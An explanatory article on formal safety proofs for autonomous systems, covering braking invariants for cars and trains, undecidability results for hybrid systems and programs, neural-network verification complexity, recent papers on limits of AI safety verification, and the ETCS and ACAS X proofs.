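# Formal Safety Proofs for Autonomous Systems: Where They Are Possible and Where They Are Not

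## What a safety proof states and the ways one can be impossible

A formal safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system never enters a state its designers have defined as unsafe. The proof applies to a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and it relies on assumptions such as a minimum braking strength. A computer usually checks every step. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) lists completed proofs for models of adaptive cruise control, the European Train Control System, quadcopters and a proposed aircraft collision-avoidance protocol. Nobody has completed one for a car that drives itself through ordinary mixed traffic.

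A common claim is that engineers can, with effort, prove safety for some control systems, but not for many of the applications people want.

Cornell distributed computing researcher Ken Birman made an early, blunt version of the claim in a 2016 blog post, *Applications with demanding safety requirements*. Birman's examples of provable systems are small programs, typically hundreds of lines long, that move an aircraft's wing flaps or control a train's brakes. Developers write such code in a restricted language and run it on a minimal operating system, sometimes one that has itself been proved, such as seL4. They may also run three copies and have a voting circuit take the majority result. Air traffic control is far too big for this approach, so its builders rely on strict specifications, procurement rules and repeated testing.

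Birman worried about self-driving cars because cars from rival makers would travel the same road at high speed without a common protocol. If they operate fully autonomously, he wrote, "we will never manage to create a safe system". He accepted that they might do better than human drivers on average, but still expected situations in which the cars would collectively fail catastrophically. This is an experienced engineer's judgement, not a theorem. He proposed a "smart highway" whose controller must give each car permission to drive. The safety-critical part would be in a core small enough to prove correct.

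### The conditional form

Every safety proof has the same form: if the model is accurate and the assumptions hold, the system never violates the specification, which is the precise statement of what counts as safe. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) writes this as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, the model m, with its design artifacts x, satisfies the guarantee Ĝ, and the assumption A holds for u, the pairing of that model with reality. On the right, the real system w in its real environment e satisfies the guarantee G. Mathematicians can prove the first condition on the left, but whether A holds depends on the real world.

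Fulton and colleagues give a teaching example that a reader can follow by hand. A car at position x drives at speed v towards a stop sign at position m. It brakes at a rate b or accelerates at a rate A, and its software chooses again at least every ε seconds. The specification is x ≤ m: the car never passes the sign. The software may always brake, but it may accelerate only when

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

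That inequality describes the worst case, in which the car accelerates for the full ε seconds before braking. The car covers εv + Aε²/2 while accelerating and reaches speed v + Aε, from which it needs another (v + Aε)²/2b to stop. Requiring the two distances to add up to at most m − x and multiplying by 2b gives the inequality. At 10 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a decision every tenth of a second, the software may accelerate only if at least about 7.5 m remain. Braking alone would take 6.25 m.

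The rule keeps v² ≤ 2b(m − x) true after every permitted acceleration, so the car still has room to stop. Braking also keeps it true, because both sides shrink by the same amount. A condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step is called an invariant. Because this condition always holds, the car can always stop before the sign and so never passes it.

The proof covers every speed, distance and sequence of choices, which no test programme could. But if ice halves the real value of b, the car slides past the sign even though the theorem is still correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that such a proof implies safety for the physical machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

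Unlike a proof, a test result concerns the real car with its real brakes. But *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that, without some model, a test gives no information about any case except the one that was run. A third kind of evidence is an estimated failure rate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars' crashes with human benchmarks. Such a rate reflects worn brakes, misread signs and everything else a modeller might forget, but it does not rule out a crash tomorrow, whereas a proof does if its assumptions hold.

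### The parts of the car

In the usual design of an autonomous car, perception software turns data from cameras, radar, and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go, planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering and braking. In end-to-end driving, one trained system does most or all of this work.

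The stop-sign proof covers only the last two stages. It takes the sign's position m as given, while a real car would get it from perception.

The car and its software form a hybrid system, one that mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions. The stop-sign car follows differential equations between decisions (position changes at rate v, speed at rate a), and the software sets a new value for a at each decision.

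Developers claim safety only within an operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines, following the standard SAE J3016, as the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed. These can include geography, time of day and kinds of traffic. Many of a proof's assumptions come from this domain. For example, excluding ice supports a higher b. Where developers cannot show safety within the domain, the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises that they may need to restrict it further.

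### Five reasons for having no proof

When engineers report that they have no safety proof, the obstacle may be any of these:

1. The statement they want to prove is false.
2. Nobody can write the specification.
3. No accurate model exists.
4. The computation is too large.
5. The general question is undecidable, so no single algorithm can answer it in every case.

People often confuse these, although their remedies have little in common. For example, a faster computer may help with the fourth but won't help with the first.

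### When the statement is false

The specification most people would ask for is that the car never hits a pedestrian. A car is doing 13.4 m/s (30 mph) when a child steps out from behind a parked van 8 m ahead. The car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It needs about 17.9 m to stop, 6.7 m before braking starts and 13.4²/(2 × 8) = 11.2 m while braking, so it hits the child at 12.6 m/s.

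Better software cannot fix this, because the car needs 11.2 m to stop even with a reaction time of zero. Swerving may help on an empty road, but "never" also covers a street with parked cars on one side and oncoming traffic on the other. The stop-sign proof's condition, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), fails at the outset because 179.6 is more than 128. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, which *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues) defines as a state that leads to a collision whatever path the car takes.

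The statement becomes true if the car was going slowly enough beforehand. The car stops within 8 m when 0.5v + v²/16 ≤ 8, which gives v ≤ 8 m/s, or 17.9 mph. The speed limit falls to 4.9 m/s if the child appears at 4 m, and to 2.9 m/s, a jogging pace, at 2 m. A statement with "never" and no minimum distance requires a limit of zero.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 came close to these numbers. A driverless Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl who had stepped out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, gives the car's speed as 17 mph (7.6 m/s) and her injuries as minor. The car hit her even though it was travelling below 8 m/s. With the example's reaction time and braking, a car at 17 mph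 stops in 7.4 m. Either she appeared closer than that, or the car reacted more slowly or braked less hard than the example assumes.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car had braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to the company's own model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car did better than a person would have, but "never hits a pedestrian" was still false. Five days after the crash, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had shown appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. This is partly a question about the car's speed before the girl appeared, and the arithmetic also suggests that this speed mattered. The car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier, and at 15 mph the example's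 car stops in 6.2 m.

The travel time that an 8 m/s speed limit would add depends on where it applies. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025), US drivers covered 2.95 trillion miles in 96 billion hours in 2024, an average of about 31 mph. At a steady 8 m/s (17.9 mph), the same miles would take 165 billion hours. A universal limit would therefore add at least 69 billion hours a year, or about 44 minutes a day for each driver on top of the present hour. Traffic lights and queues would raise the figure further.

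Few people want such slow driving on a motorway, and safety there does not require it. Some methods that Mehdipour and colleagues review assume an obstacle in every space the sensors cannot observe, so the vehicle has to drive slowly only where a child could be hiding. Wales provides a rough estimate of how much travel time lower speeds add on such streets. In September 2023, it cut the default limit on roads with street lighting from 30 to 20 mph (8.9 m/s). The Welsh Government estimated the extra travel time at 1 billion minutes a year, or about 50 seconds per car journey.

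That estimate allows for speeding, since free-flowing traffic on 20 mph roads averages 26 mph. A car whose safety proof depends on its speed must stay within the limit the proof assumes. With a hard ceiling of 17.9 mph and the same delay from congestion, the Welsh calculation gives nearly 4 billion minutes, or about three minutes a journey.

Even the smaller figure was contentious. The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022) valued the lost time at more than the benefits, with "significant uncertainty" about the effect on journey times, but ministers went ahead. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) reports that by the end of 2024, collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads had fallen 22.5% from their level in the second quarter of 2023, against 4.7% in England. A robust evaluation, however,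 needs at least three years of data. A proof can show which speed makes the statement true, but whether the added safety justifies longer journeys is a political choice.

### Specifications, models and computation

Some safety requirements are hard to state formally. "Never hits a pedestrian" is easy to write down, but Mehdipour and colleagues note that there is no obvious formula for the combination of distance and approach speed that would not look dangerous to the pedestrian. Traffic law is written in ordinary language and varies by country, and its rules sometimes conflict, so a specification must also rank them. Requirements for perception are even harder to state, because a proof would need a formal definition of seeing correctly. Fulton and colleagues call this difficult in general and suggest narrower requirements, such as that an object does not vanish between one video frame and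 the next. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) adds that in practice engineers leave much of a real system's behaviour unspecified because there is so much of it.

A safety proof also depends on a model of the system and its surroundings. Fulton and colleagues observe that existing methods assume the system has the positions of all relevant obstacles, at least within some error. These methods also assume that the designer has a complete description of what every road user might do, and equations of motion accurate enough to predict the result. These assumptions are reasonable for a train on a reserved track, but on a city street the one about other people's behavior is the weakest.

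A modeller can make that description cover more of what real people do by loosening it, for instance by letting each pedestrian move in any direction at up to running speed. But the looser model also contains more collisions that no car could avoid, so the specification soon becomes false again, or true only for a car that hardly moves. If the description is tightened so that pedestrians obey the law, the theorem can be proved, but the assumption is doubtful. Much of the argument over driving proofs is about how tight the description should be.

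A safety proof can also be impossible in practice because it requires too much computation. Suppose a method divides each quantity into 100 steps and checks every combination. One car, described by two numbers for position, one for speed and one for heading, has 100 million states. Ten cars have 10⁸⁰. Good methods avoid checking every combination, and hand-guided theorem proving can cover any number of cars at once when the manoeuvre is simple enough, such as following a lane. But the typical models in Fulton and colleagues' account have only 10 to 15 differential equations. Mehdipour and colleagues judge it infeasible to verify fully autonomous driving in advance at the level of the whole system. Most of the methods they review for general traffic work during the drive. The software computes the reachable set, which contains all the states the vehicles could get to from their current ones,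 and keeps an emergency manoeuvre ready in case it finds no safe plan in time. This replaces one enormous calculation with many small ones, but each must finish within a fraction of a second.

For most classes of hybrid system, safety is undecidable: no algorithm can correctly determine for every member whether it ever reaches an unsafe state. Individual systems can still be proved safe. The stop-sign car is a hybrid system, and its proof takes a few lines of algebra.

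## Theorems about what cannot be decided or proved

The oldest undecidability result for computers concerns the halting problem: given a program and an input, does the program ever stop? Running the program confirms a "yes" as soon as it stops, but however long it has run without stopping, it may still stop later. Alan Turing proved in 1936, in a slightly different form, that no single program answers this correctly in every case. A short proof in Pérez-Acle (2026), *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, comes down to three steps:

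1. Suppose a program D always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program halts on any given input.
2. Write a program G that takes a program's code as its input and uses D to find out whether that program halts when it runs on its own code. G then does the opposite: it loops forever if D's output is "halts", and stops if the output is "never halts".
3. Run G on its own code. Whichever output D gives, G does the other thing. D is wrong about G, so no such D exists.

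Safety has the same problem. For any program M, we can write a new one that simulates M internally and performs a forbidden action if M halts. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts, so a perfect safety checker could also determine whether any program halts. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Nobody knows of a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes any test of practical length.

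Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof assumes that a program that runs forever without output lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Some other program, Q, has the property. For any program M, we can build a new program that runs M silently and then behaves like Q. The new program has the property if M halts and lacks it if M runs forever, so an algorithm that could tell whether any given program has the property would solve the halting problem.

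Rice's theorem covers only a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that an algorithm can decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, because that is a fact about the description. Engineers routinely use this exception. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever open a valve, but one pass through the code can establish that a program contains no instruction that opens the valve, which implies that it never will.

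Rice's theorem also does not rule out safety proofs for individual programs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) calls it a misreading to conclude from undecidability that a particular program has no safety proof. In the title, Π₁ refers to a claim about all cases and Σ₁ to a claim that some case exists. One bad run shows that a program is unsafe, but showing that it is safe takes a proof, usually one that uses an invariant like the stop-sign car's. Some safe programs have no safety proof in a given mathematical theory, but an engineer cannot tell from undecidability alone whether a particular braking controller is one of them.

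### Where hybrid systems become undecidable

The central question for hybrid systems is reachability, which asks whether a system can get from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one. A hybrid automaton models such a system with a finite number of modes (such as "accelerating" and "braking"), variables that change continuously within each mode, and rules for jumping between modes. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) shows for which kinds of hybrid automata an algorithm can always answer the reachability question.

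Reachability is decidable for timed automata, in which every variable is a clock that advances at rate 1. It is also decidable for initialized rectangular automata, in which each variable may change at any rate within a fixed range. For example, a tank's water level might fall at 2 to 4 cm/s with the valve in one position and rise at 1 to 3 cm/s with it in the other. The automaton cannot compare variables that have different rate ranges, and it must assign a variable a new value whenever that variable's range changes. Henzinger and colleagues translate such an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. The resulting algorithm's memory use grows only polynomially with the automaton's size, though its running time may grow exponentially.

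Reachability becomes undecidable if even one variable can change its rate and keep its value. Adding one stopwatch (a clock that can pause) to a timed automaton is enough. The proof shows that such an automaton can imitate a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can carry out any computation. Its only operations are adding 1 to a counter, subtracting 1, and testing for zero. Mitra's lecture slides *Reachability analysis* give a seven-instruction program that multiplies 2 by 3 on such a machine. The halting problem is undecidable for two-counter machines, so reachability is undecidable for the automata that can imitate them.

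The automaton stores a whole number in the value of a clock. A clock value of 2 stands for a count of 0, 1 for a count of 1, ½ for 2, ¼ for 3, and so on. Adding 1 to the count means halving the clock value, which the automaton can do with a variable z that runs at rate 1 or 2.

The automaton works in rounds of 4 seconds. Clock c starts a round at some value x, returns to zero when it reaches 4, and so ends the round at x again. In the first round, z starts from zero at the moment c reaches 4. It runs at rate 1 for the x seconds that remain, so it also ends at x. In the second round, z continues from x at rate 2 and reaches 8 after (8 − x)/2 seconds. At that moment the automaton resets c to zero with x/2 seconds of the round left, so c ends at x/2. Using the two rates in the opposite order doubles x, which subtracts 1 from the count.

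This works only if z keeps the value x when its rate changes from 1 to 2. An initialized automaton would have to overwrite z at that point, losing the value. Letting z keep its value is enough that an engineer could build an automaton that enters an unsafe mode exactly when a chosen computer program halts.

A car has that freedom. When it switches from accelerating to braking, the rate of change of its speed jumps from A to −b, but the speed continues from its current value. Any sensible braking rule also compares speed with distance. The stop-sign car therefore lies outside both decidable classes, but it still has a short proof. An algorithm is certain to settle the question for any system in a decidable class, given enough time, whereas for other systems someone has to find a proof and may fail.

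The construction also requires physically impossible precision. Encoding a count of 60 requires a clock value of 2⁻⁵⁹ seconds, less than two billionths of a billionth of a second. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the encoding relies on how finely a continuous quantity can be divided, not on how large it can grow. This suggests that theorists might recover a positive result by ignoring differences too small to matter.

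### What approximation and proof rules recover

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke introduced one way of doing so in 2012, called delta-decidability. The user chooses a small margin δ, and the algorithm shows either that the system is safe or that it becomes unsafe if its description changes by up to δ. The algorithm always finishes for runs of bounded length.

A "safe" answer means that the system really is safe, but an "unsafe" answer can mean either that it is unsafe or that it is safe by less than the margin. If δ lets the stop sign move by 10 cm, a car that always stops 5 cm short may get the "unsafe" answer, though an engineer would probably want to redesign that car anyway. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) describes the approach as weakening the meaning of a statement to make it decidable.

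The other approach keeps exact meanings but does not guarantee that an algorithm will finish. Differential dynamic logic is a language for statements such as "after every run of this controller and these equations of motion, x ≤ m", with rules for proving them. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no mechanical set of sound rules proves every true statement of this kind. The theorem applies even to computer programs alone or differential equations alone, because each can express whole-number arithmetic.

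*The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2012) proves that a logic for hybrid systems is complete relative to differential equations. If an oracle supplied every true statement about differential equations, the rules of the logic could derive every true statement about hybrid systems. Combining software with motion therefore creates no new kind of unprovable truth, since any truth the rules cannot derive depends on a missing fact about continuous motion.

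Platzer proved the same relative to step-by-step programs, which is more surprising, because a program can only approximate continuous motion. Take a point that circles the origin, with x changing at rate y and y at rate −x. The true motion keeps x² + y² constant. A program that moves the point in straight steps of length h multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h² at every step, so its point spirals outwards. The program can still be used to prove that if x² + y² starts at 1 or less, it stays below 1.1 for 10 seconds, because with steps of 0.009 seconds the total growth is under 10%. A longer period needs shorter steps. Platzer's added axiom therefore requires, for each length of time, some tolerance and some step size small enough to keep the error within it.

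Both theorems need an oracle that nobody can build. Abou El Wafa and Platzer proved that a true statement about reachability has a proof without an oracle if it stays true under sufficiently small changes. Reachability means that some run of the system gets to a target. In practice, the condition about small changes mostly means writing x > 0 where an engineer might have written x ≥ 0. The result holds even when the system can run for any length of time and repeat its loops any number of times.

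This theorem is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a system can reach an unsafe state, and would still be able to after small changes, there is a proof that it can. For statements about every run, the theorem covers only loop-free programs and motion within fixed bounds. The stop-sign controller decides again every ε seconds for as long as the car drives, so the theorem does not cover statements about all of its runs.

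### Neural networks: decidable but slow

For neural networks of the common ReLU type, the difficulty is computing time rather than halting. Each ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. One pass through the network takes a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. The basic verification question is whether any input in a permitted range produces a forbidden output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this question is NP-complete. A proposed bad input is quick to check, but every known method of finding one, or of showing that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case.

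An algorithm exists because each unit is either on or off. Once a verifier fixes the on-off pattern, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers rule out most of them without checking each one.

Verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each true-or-false variable of the puzzle becomes an input between 0 and 1. The condition "p or q or r" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which equals 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if any of them is 1. Two more units per input compute ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(½ − p), which equals ½ only when p is exactly 0 or 1. The forbidden output is the one in which every condition gives 1 and every such sum gives ½. The network can produce it exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all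 networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

This result concerns a single pass through the network. A network that steers a moving car forms a hybrid system with the car, so the earlier theorems also apply to proofs about the whole drive.

### Four papers from 2026

Several recent papers apply these classical results to AI. Their assumptions differ, and two of the papers draw conclusions that their theorems do not support.

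Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides whether it may run. The paper assumes that the programs are written in a language able to express any computation, that they have no time limit, that the rule concerns visible behaviour, and that a machine can check the evidence for every verdict. Under these assumptions, no rulebook admits every safe program and no unsafe one. A rulebook can, however, list every unsafe program and no safe one, because the forbidden action is itself the evidence. For some other rules, such as the requirement that a program eventually answers every request, no rulebook can list exactly the programs that comply or exactly those that don't.

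The paper also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify, provided the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be false, so none exists, and the program never performs the forbidden action. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

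A time limit makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a lot of computation. A similar self-referring program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that finishes early is wrong about it. An always-correct checker must therefore spend about the whole time limit on some programs, roughly as long as it would take to run them. Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that such cases are rare among ordinary programs. Of 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught all of those. Real software differs from random programs, though it is not usually written to defeat its own checker.

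Gumbau Mezquita models an artificial general intelligence as an arbitrary Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The first result is essentially Rice's theorem: no algorithm can certify the behaviour of all such machines without errors or omissions. The second result addresses the objection that real computers are finite. It uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether the property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search gives an answer for one fixed finite configuration, though the search may take far too long to complete. A carmaker has only a few fixed configurations, so the result about all possible configurations does little to limit it.

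The third result concerns machines that rewrite themselves. If an update rule makes some safe programs unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update preserves its safety status. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a certificate of lasting safety, but this does not follow. For example, a program could output a single digit and replace itself every hour with one that outputs the next digit, returning to 0 after 9. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet it would plainly never output a number above 9, even if the same update rule made other programs unsafe. As with halting, the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out proofs about particular ones.

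*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves a theorem about single decisions. Let x be a record of one input, the system's output and the policy it should obey. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a record full of random detail has high complexity. The theorem applies to any proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. For each such system, if n is large enough, there is no proof for any x of the combined statement "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x exceeds n".

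A small program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some string x has no description of n bits or fewer, and then print that x. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, the program is therefore a description of x far shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proved statement.

The paper then concludes, as a corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity. This does not follow either, because the only obstacle is the second half of the combined statement, that the record has high complexity. Proving that of a long string is impossible whether or not a policy is involved. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. Suppose the policy is that a car must be able to stop before an obstacle, and the record contains its speed, its distance, its braking strength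 and a million bits of random camera noise. The noise makes the record complex, but the proof of compliance is the same line of arithmetic with or without it. As Kang and Kim note in another context, if a computer can always complete a check, any true result of that check is provable in ordinary arithmetic. The corollary also conflicts with Hasan's recommended remedy that each decision carry its own proof of compliance, which would be impossible if no such proof existed.

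Kang and Kim show that even a very good AI cannot get around undecidability. They model a system in which a trained model proposes proofs and a checker tests them. If the underlying question is undecidable, any such system with a rule for giving up will give up on infinitely many problems that have an answer. A better model finds more of the answers within a given budget, but its failure to find a proof never shows that there is none.

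### What follows for a vehicle

These theorems rule out a method that works for every system, but a proof for one system may still be possible. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from them, as people sometimes do, that nobody can prove a self-driving car safe. A carmaker needs only one program that drives well enough and has a proof, and it can choose the program with the proof in mind. Kang and Kim draw the same lesson for systems that contain AI agents, arguing that engineers should build them so that a safety proof exists before deployment, rather than build first and look for a proof afterwards.

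The assumptions also fit cars poorly. Driving software has fixed memory, and its control loop must produce each command before a deadline. Pérez-Acle's theorem about unlimited programs therefore does not apply to it, although the result about time limits does. That result causes difficulty for programs that inspect their own checker, which a braking controller does not need to do. Once a modeller adds the car's continuous motion, safety becomes undecidable again, but only for the general class of hybrid systems, which also includes the stop-sign car.

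For a car in mixed traffic, then, undecidability explains less of the difficulty of proving safety than the other obstacles do. Even if every class of hybrid system were decidable, some collisions would still be unavoidable and models of other road users would still be doubtful. Undecidability does explain why no tool can take any vehicle design and always return a correct answer about whether it is safe.

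A usable tool must therefore sometimes fail to finish or reject safe designs. The eBPF verifier in Linux does the latter, admitting extensions to the operating system's core only if it can prove them safe. When it rejects a harmless program, the programmer rewrites the program. How often a tool rejects safe programs depends on how crude its test is. In Pérez-Acle's exhaustive count of tiny finite programs, the rule "contains no forbidden action anywhere" admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. An exact test was possible for all of these programs, so the safe ones were rejected because the rule was crude, not because of undecidability.

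A crude test can require a vehicle to keep more distance or drive more slowly than safety demands. Suppose a verifier cannot track a continuously changing speed and uses a range instead. The stop-sign car, braking from 10 m/s at 8 m/s², takes 1.25 seconds to stop. Its speed during that time is between 0 and 10 m/s, so the verifier allows for a stopping distance of up to 12.5 m, twice the actual 6.25 m. It would therefore reject a safe controller that starts braking 8 m before the stop sign.

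The controller would pass verification if the designer had the car brake from 12.5 m away, or kept the 8 m braking point and limited the approach speed to 8 m/s, although the car can actually stop within 8 m from 11.3 m/s. The remaining option is to use more computation. If the verifier divides the speed range into N equal bands and treats each separately, its estimate of the stopping distance falls to 6.25 × (1 + 1/N) metres. With four bands the estimate is 7.8 m, and the verifier accepts the original controller. This takes little computation for one car and one speed, but a model with twelve quantities, each divided into four bands, has almost 17 million combinations.

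## Completed proofs for trains, aircraft and cruise control

The braking rule from the stop-sign car, a teaching example, also appears in a proof about trains. At level 3 of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a signalling standard, a control centre radios each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a certain point on the track. That point moves forward as the train ahead clears the line. Platzer and Quesel (2009) proved in *European Train Control System* that a train following a corrected version of this protocol never overruns its authority.

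If the control centre never gives two trains movement authority over the same stretch of track at once, and each train stays within its own stretch, no two trains can collide, however many are on the line. The proof therefore has to cover only one train and the messages it receives.

### A braking proof from start to finish

A train has speed v and is at distance d from the end of its authority, by which it must stop. It brakes at a rate b and accelerates at up to A, and its controller makes a new decision at least once every e seconds.

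As with the stop-sign car, the invariant is that the train still has room to stop:

v² ≤ 2bd

The margin, M = 2bd − v², is the difference between the two sides. While the train moves with acceleration a, d shrinks at rate v and v² grows at rate 2av, so M changes at rate −2(a + b)v. Since v is the distance covered per second, M falls by 2(a + b) for every metre travelled.

When the train brakes, a = −b and M stays constant, so the invariant remains true. When it accelerates at A for a whole cycle, it travels ev + Ae²/2 metres and M falls by 2(A + b)(ev + Ae²/2). The invariant survives if M was at least that large at the start of the cycle. Writing this out and dividing by 2b gives the condition for accelerating:

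d ≥ v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev)

This is the stop-sign car's condition in another form. It also covers gentler acceleration and shorter cycles, because both use up less of the margin. M never rises during a cycle, so if the invariant is true at the end of the cycle, it was true throughout.

The train starts in a state from which it can stop, and every cycle preserves the invariant, so d never becomes negative.

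Suppose the train is travelling at 40 m/s (144 km/h), with b = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and e = 1 s. Its braking distance is 800 m. In one second of acceleration it covers 40.25 m, and each of those metres adds half a metre to the braking distance, so accelerating requires another 1.5 × 40.25 = 60.4 m. The train may therefore accelerate only if at least 860.4 m remain. As a check, after that second it is travelling at 40.5 m/s and needs 820.1 m to stop. Adding the 40.25 m already covered gives 860.4 m.

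Platzer and Quesel also proved that this is the shortest safe distance. With any shorter distance, some permitted sequence of events takes the train past the end of its authority.

### What the train proof assumes and what it cost

The full model is more general. An authority can end in a speed limit instead of a stop, and messages can arrive at any time or get lost. The control centre can issue a new authority whenever it likes, but the new one must leave the train enough room to brake from the speed the old one allowed. Suppose a train has permission to pass a point at 30 m/s, and the centre now wants it to stop. With b = 1 m/s², the new stopping point must be at least 450 m beyond the old point, or a train that was obeying its earlier instructions may be unable to comply. If the old authority ended in a stop, the centre may never move the end closer to the train. The centre can still order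 emergency braking, but the theorem does not guarantee that the train will stop before an obstacle within its authority, such as a fallen tree.

The official specification included neither this rule nor the braking distance, and the first model Platzer and Quesel built from it was unsafe. Finding these missing conditions was arguably more useful than proving the final theorem.

They then allowed for wind, friction and imprecise brakes by letting the actual acceleration exceed the commanded one by up to u. The same proof works with b − u in place of b and A + u in place of A. With u = 0.1 m/s², the train in the example needs 956 m instead of 860 m.

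The proof assumes that the control centre divides the track without overlaps, which requires knowing where the rear of each train is, and that the crossing gates work. Platzer and Quesel expected these properties to be much easier to establish, but did not prove them in this study. They did prove that a train can reach any point on the line if it gets the right permissions. Without such a result, a controller that never let the train move would also count as a success.

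The proofs used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. KeYmaera X has since replaced it. The user describes the system as a short program containing differential equations, states the property to prove and usually supplies the invariant. The prover splits the claim into smaller ones until only statements about real numbers remain. An algorithm can decide whether these are true, but its running time grows very quickly with the number of variables.

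The main safety proof took 250 seconds on one processor core and needed no manual steps. Adding disturbances raised this to 390 seconds and five manual steps. A version with the kind of speed regulator real trains use took 509 seconds and 16 manual steps. These figures do not include the time people spent working out what to prove.

### Checking an aircraft system that already existed

Platzer and Quesel could correct their train controller until the proof succeeded, but researchers studying ACAS X had to analyze the existing design. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large airliners. ACAS X advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn. Its core is a table that scores each possible piece of advice in each situation. The scores weigh the risk of a near-collision, in which two aircraft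 come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, against the nuisance of alerting the pilot.

The table was too big to verify directly, with more than 29 million regions between its entries. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead worked out where each piece of advice would be safe, then compared the results with the table.

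When the advice is to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) or more, the model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches that rate of climb. The lowest compliant path is a parabola followed by a straight line, and every other compliant path lies above it. An intruder is therefore safe if it is more than 100 ft below the lowest path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally.

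An aircraft that starts in level flight takes 5.6 seconds to climb 100 ft along this path. If an intruder at the same height is closing at 1,000 ft/s, the advice is safe only when the two aircraft are more than about 6,050 ft apart. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and the aircraft flies level during that time, the minimum safe distance rises to about 11,050 ft.

Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove such regions safe for all values of the speeds, delays and accelerations. They described each region in two ways and proved the descriptions equivalent. One description refers to every future moment and is easier to prove safe. The other is a list of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. Most of the proof effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables.

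The model has only two aircraft. Both fly in straight lines when seen from above, and the intruder's vertical speed never changes. The pilot always complies within the assumed delay. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee. The comparison with the table also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds.

The table contains scores for 648 billion combinations of values, and a full check took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The first comparison covered the roughly 196 billion combinations in which no earlier advice was in effect. In about 15 billion of these, the table's advice failed the safety condition even though other available advice met it.

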